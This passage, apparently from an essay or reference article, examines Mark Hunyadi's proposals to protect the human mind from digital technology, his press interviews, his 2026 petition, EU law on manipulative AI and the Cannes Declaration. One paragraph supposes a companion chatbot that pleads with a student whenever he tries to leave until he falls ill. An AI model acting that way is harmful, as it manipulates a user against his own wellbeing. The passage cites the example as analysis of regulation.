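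A more awkward difference from the seabed is that people have their own views about what is good for them. Hunyadi accuses digital services of treating their users like children, and a liberal could say the same of an international body that looks after everyone's mind. He would reply that such a body need not regulate particular uses, and that by "mind" he means a general way of relating to the world, not the sum of individual minds. But someone would still have to decide which ways of relating to the world count as flourishing.

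He calls this body the High International Authority of the Human Mind. It would assess technologies with a strong effect on minds and society before they went on sale, as regulators do with medicines. In 2022, it would have set conditions for selling ChatGPT worldwide rather than banning it. The delay would have given people time to prepare and to debate what ChatGPT was for.

The declaration has eight short articles. They describe the mind as free, inalienable and universal, but vulnerable because the world shapes it. They would protect it against harmful intrusion and give it a right to rest and not to be solicited. People would also have a right to natural relations with the world, and fair access to education, culture and information. States would support research on the mind that is not limited to the brain, and would set up the Authority, with international sanctions for abuses.

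Much of this is again a list of rights in familiar language. Hunyadi makes fun of companies and European officials who copy their digital ethics from the four principles of bioethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and then add transparency. His own Article 4 calls for technologies that follow transparent principles, respect human rights and benefit humanity without causing harm. The new element is the right to natural relations with the world, which would be hard to apply. For example, if a deaf woman keeps up with her friends mainly by text message, it is not clear what a more natural relation would be for her.

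Hunyadi admits that the Authority could at first have only moral force, which is hard to reconcile with articles that provide for authorising products and punishing abuses. He thinks the declaration would still be worth making. The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen also had serious faults, he writes, but it changed how human beings saw themselves.

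## In the French-language press and in public campaigns

According to GESDA, Hunyadi regularly covers current philosophy for the literary supplement of Le Temps, a daily in French-speaking Switzerland. The Belgian and French press has also interviewed him. His book on trust came out in November 2020, during Belgium's second lockdown, and in 2021 two newspapers interviewed him about how Covid had affected trust.

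### Two interviews about Covid

The Belgian daily Le Soir published Pascal Martin's *Le télétravail nous livre à la machine* (2021) ("Teleworking hands us over to the machine") on 5 March. Many Belgians had had enough of the restrictions by then, and Martin asked Hunyadi whether this was a crisis of trust. Hunyadi didn't think it was a general crisis, in the way that people speak of an oil crisis, because people distrusted particular institutions and politicians. He thought lockdown had shown how much people normally rely on trust. They used to touch things without thinking, and suddenly they had to disinfect their hands.

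He was harsher about the government. During the first lockdown it had seemed reasonable to put ordinary life on hold, but a year later he thought the authorities were treating citizens like children and sacrificing their mental health. He would have preferred the authorities to explain the measures and rely on people to follow them, as Sweden partly did. He said that citizens trusted authorities who did not trust them back, and that this was making people depressed and resigned, though not yet rebellious.

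This applies Hunyadi's theory of trust to the state, where it doesn't fit very well. The driver in his favourite example trusts the oncoming driver, but she also relies on speed limits and breath tests, which hardly anyone takes as an insult. A limit on gatherings can similarly help someone with weak lungs who has to take the bus. Sweden's example is also inconclusive, since by March 2021 it had several times as many Covid deaths per head as Norway or Finland, but fewer than Belgium.

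Hunyadi also told Martin that remote work no longer brings people together or helps them flourish, and is reduced to completing a task in a system that others have set up. He compared this with his image of the individual in a cockpit, who never fails at anything and so gains no experience of the world. He called teleworking a metaphor for the hold of digital capitalism, accelerated by Covid, and he expected some of it to stay. But an insurance clerk fills in much the same screens at the office as at home, and it was the lockdown, not the software, that stopped her having lunch with her colleagues in 2021.

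In March, Hunyadi said that digital technology would go on destroying trust. In August, he told La Croix that it bypasses trust rather than destroying it. A traveller who wants a good hotel, for example, can rely on an algorithm instead of her friends' advice or her own experience. The second version is closer to his book and also explains why people resist so little, since they don't notice the loss. He imagined a future in which people would pay for the thrill of trusting someone, as those with desk jobs now pay to pedal in a gym.

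La Croix asked whether the new appreciation of trust or the new dependence on technology would prove stronger. Hunyadi made no prediction. He said the pandemic had given digital companies an extraordinary opportunity, but arguments over health data had also made people notice that an app serves its operator's purposes as well as its user's. He did not want anyone to become a technophobe, and he considered apps for diabetics and mushroom pickers very useful. He thought digital technology was hard to oppose because it spreads through thousands of such small services, each with satisfied users. He recommended teaching children about it and disconnecting from time to time, but considered both measures far from sufficient.

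By the end of 2021, Hunyadi was lecturing on the mind rather than on trust. The philosophers Cynthia Fleury and Camille Riquier hosted his talk on "the digital life of the mind" at the Institut Catholique de Paris (ICP) on 8 December, according to ICP's *Réécouter la conférence de Mark Hunyadi*. In La Croix he had criticised digital capitalism, but in his 2024 book he wrote that criticism could not stop there, since serious uses of digital technology also accustom people to instant satisfaction.

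### Rise for the Mind

On 9 March 2026, Hunyadi launched a petition in French and English on Change.org, *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l’esprit humain* ("AI: let us rise to protect the human mind"). He begins with harms he assumes are well known, such as addiction, disinformation and threats to democracy, then asks what place people want for the human mind among ever more powerful technical systems. He calls digital technology combined with AI a metatechnology, meaning that it can absorb all other technologies and spread to every part of life. He accepts that its benefits are immense, but he fears for the form of human existence, especially that of future generations, because people now shop, learn, work and amuse themselves through interfaces that organise their behaviour.

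His remedy is a universal declaration of the sovereignty of the mind, the principle that technical systems should not govern the human mind. "Sovereignty" is a surprising choice of word, because in La Croix he had praised trust for dislodging the individual's sovereign will, and in the 2024 book he wrote that the mind is porous and that the world always conditions it. He can answer that a sovereign country still trades with its neighbours, and that he means the human mind in general, not each person's will. But many signatories will probably take the word to mean that nobody should tell them what to think, which is closer to the individualism he criticises.

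The petition is also much milder than the book. Hunyadi leaves out the international authority, the authorisation of products before sale and the sanctions, and asks only for a declaration. He writes that the aim is to give innovation a direction, not to slow it. Yet in 2024 he had argued in the authority's favour that it would have delayed ChatGPT.

Hunyadi could reply that medicines regulators also delay products and that medicine still advances. That is a good defence of delay, but he would be conceding that his proposal would cause it. Someone who signs the petition cannot tell whether they are supporting a statement of principle or a licensing body. Hunyadi even gives the declaration two names, one about the sovereignty of the mind and one about its rights.

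Companies may accept the milder version more readily, and the campaign's organisers know business well. Three of the four people who run it with Hunyadi come from In Principo, a consultancy that helps organisations work collectively, and one of them spent more than twenty years as a human resources director at L'Oréal. The fourth is Anna Bánfi, a business coach whom Hunyadi thanks as his wife in the 2024 book. According to Rise for the Mind, several of them want AI to serve the people who use it at work, a more modest goal than protecting the mind as the common heritage of humanity.

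A separate ethics and scientific committee of six advises the campaign and spreads the idea. Its best-known member is Giuliano da Empoli, a writer and political adviser whose novel *The Wizard of the Kremlin* is about power and manipulation in Russia. Nathalie Sonnac, a media economist, sat on the French broadcasting regulator from 2015 to 2021. Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist, and Nicolas van Zeebroeck, an economist, both teach at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and helped found FARI, the Brussels AI institute. Ioan Roxin works on digital technology in education, and Francis Jutand wrote *L'IA des Lumières*.

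The campaign wants states to adopt a legal text, but it does not present any of the six as a specialist in law. Sonnac, who spent years as a regulator, probably comes closest.

By 24 April 2026, nearly seven weeks after the launch, 414 people had signed, which is very few for an appeal to the citizens of the world. Hunyadi compares the declaration he wants with the Declaration of the Rights of Man, but that was adopted by an assembly that had just taken power from a king. His would need the support of governments, and a petition this small gives them little reason to act.

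### What EU law already covers

The petition's main legal claim is that current rules, including those of the European Union, protect users' data but do not protect users from the effects of the technological ecosystem itself. This reasonably describes the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, but not EU law today.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bars companies from exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, and its preamble recognises that harm can build up over time.

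EU law also regulates online platforms for reasons other than data protection. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, children and people's mental well-being. The preamble mentions designs that may encourage addiction.

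Suppose a student talks to a companion chatbot every evening. If it pleads with him whenever he tries to leave, and he stays up night after night until he becomes ill, the company may well have broken the AI Act. But even if the chatbot is honest and pleasant and never asks him to stay, he might stop seeing his friends because it is always available and they aren't. It is hard to name a forbidden technique in that case, but this kind of slow change worries Hunyadi most.

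In the 2024 book he criticised the AI Act more carefully. He wrote that it came after the fact, under the influence of lobbyists, and considered only the individual rights of users. The last criticism does not apply to the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which deal with effects on society. But each company assesses only its own service, and no one has to assess what happens to people when they reach their bank, their children's school, their doctor and most of their friends through the same screen. The petition would have been right to say that EU law deals with harmful techniques and services one at a time, and not with dependence on all of them together.

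Hunyadi has also given EU regulation qualified support, although he once compared defining users' rights with painting a window on the wall of one's cell. In March 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, he told Martin that people should be glad of Europe's work on regulating the big American platforms, even if it kept to the logic of the market. Van Zeebroeck similarly regrets that European laws only adjust existing practices at the margins and cannot challenge the way digital businesses operate.

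### The Cannes Declaration

Less than four weeks before he launched the petition, Hunyadi had signed a text with far more specific demands. The International Forum on Digital and Democracy's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026) is dated 12 February and carries the names of fifteen people attending the World AI Cannes Festival. They met behind closed doors, then presented the text at the festival, according to DataEthics.eu's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of the Mind* (2026).

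Hunyadi's fellow signatories include Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, where he is a member. Hunyadi had called that law too late and too narrow. They also include Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission; Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; and Gry Hasselbalch, the academic director of DataEthics.eu. Re-Imagine Europa's *Cannes Declaration* (2026) also lists Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, though she is not among the original fifteen.

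The signatories are mainly worried about persuasion. People ask chatbots for advice and tell them their fears, and a handful of companies or states could use this to influence what hundreds of millions of people believe. The declaration calls this business of shaping beliefs and preferences the "capitalism of minds". The signatories want limits on human-like AI services whose purpose or foreseeable effect is simulated intimacy. Providers would have to warn users about dependency and make it easy to leave, and they could not build in emotional traps. Because a foreseeable effect is enough, these limits could cover the student's honest chatbot as well as the one that pleads.

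They also want closer scrutiny of AI in politics, education, employment and essential services, an international agreement on red lines, and better public education. They argue that Europe should build more of its own open-source AI models and that nobody should use these for manipulative companions. They asked public authorities to reply publicly and name the measures they would take within twelve months. Like Hunyadi in the petition, they deny wanting to stop innovation.

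Some of this is in tension with Hunyadi's book. He complains there that the EU never asks whether people should have to be connected, and the complaint seems to apply to a programme of European AI models as well. He also means more by education than lessons in using AI well; he means everything that forms a mind through contact with the world. In his view, a mind that met the world only through screens would have little to learn from, however skilled it became at using them. The declaration does call for preserving critical thinking, but as one skill alongside digital literacy.

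The legal argument also differs. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the Cannes signatories hold that this freedom must now include protection against the manipulation of thought on an industrial scale. Hunyadi argues for a new declaration because he thinks existing rights are not enough, so his position might seem to contradict the argument he signed.

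The two positions are compatible because they deal with different problems. One is deliberate manipulation, as when a company designs a chatbot to change people's votes without their noticing. The company wrongs those people, and an old right can cover this new kind of wrong. The other problem, which is Hunyadi's subject, is the gradual change of habits that nobody intends and everyone accepts. He wrote in 2024 that the idea of the human mind stands above individual rights without cancelling them, and the Cannes signatories present their text as a continuation of his proposed declaration.

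But the better the Cannes approach works, the less a new declaration would add. If courts came to read freedom of thought as a right to a healthy environment for thinking, they would protect much of what Hunyadi wants to protect, under treaties that most states have already ratified. He would then have to base his case on issues that Article 18 could not cover under any interpretation, such as whether people should have to live online at all, which the petition hardly mentions.

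The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) raised a simpler objection. He quoted the signatories' call for a firm boundary against systems that manipulate thought at scale, and replied that advertising and commercial media had been doing this long before AI. Taken literally, the boundary would indeed rule out much television. Downes added that Cannes is also synonymous with advertising, which he calls "the original fake news".

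The signatories partly answer this in their own text. A car advertisement shows everyone the same film and gathers no information about them, whereas a chatbot can talk to a lonely man every night, remember his fears and tailor its replies to them. The difference is real but one of degree, since online advertisers were tracking people across the web and adjusting their offers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. It justifies stricter rules for AI companions, but it does not justify leaving advertising alone.

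Hunyadi has less trouble with the objection than his fellow signatories do. He already draws on Marcuse, who criticised consumer society in the age of television, and he does not think manipulation is the main danger. In his view, the change is that people now have to use digital systems to do almost anything, whereas they could always switch off the television and still pay their taxes.
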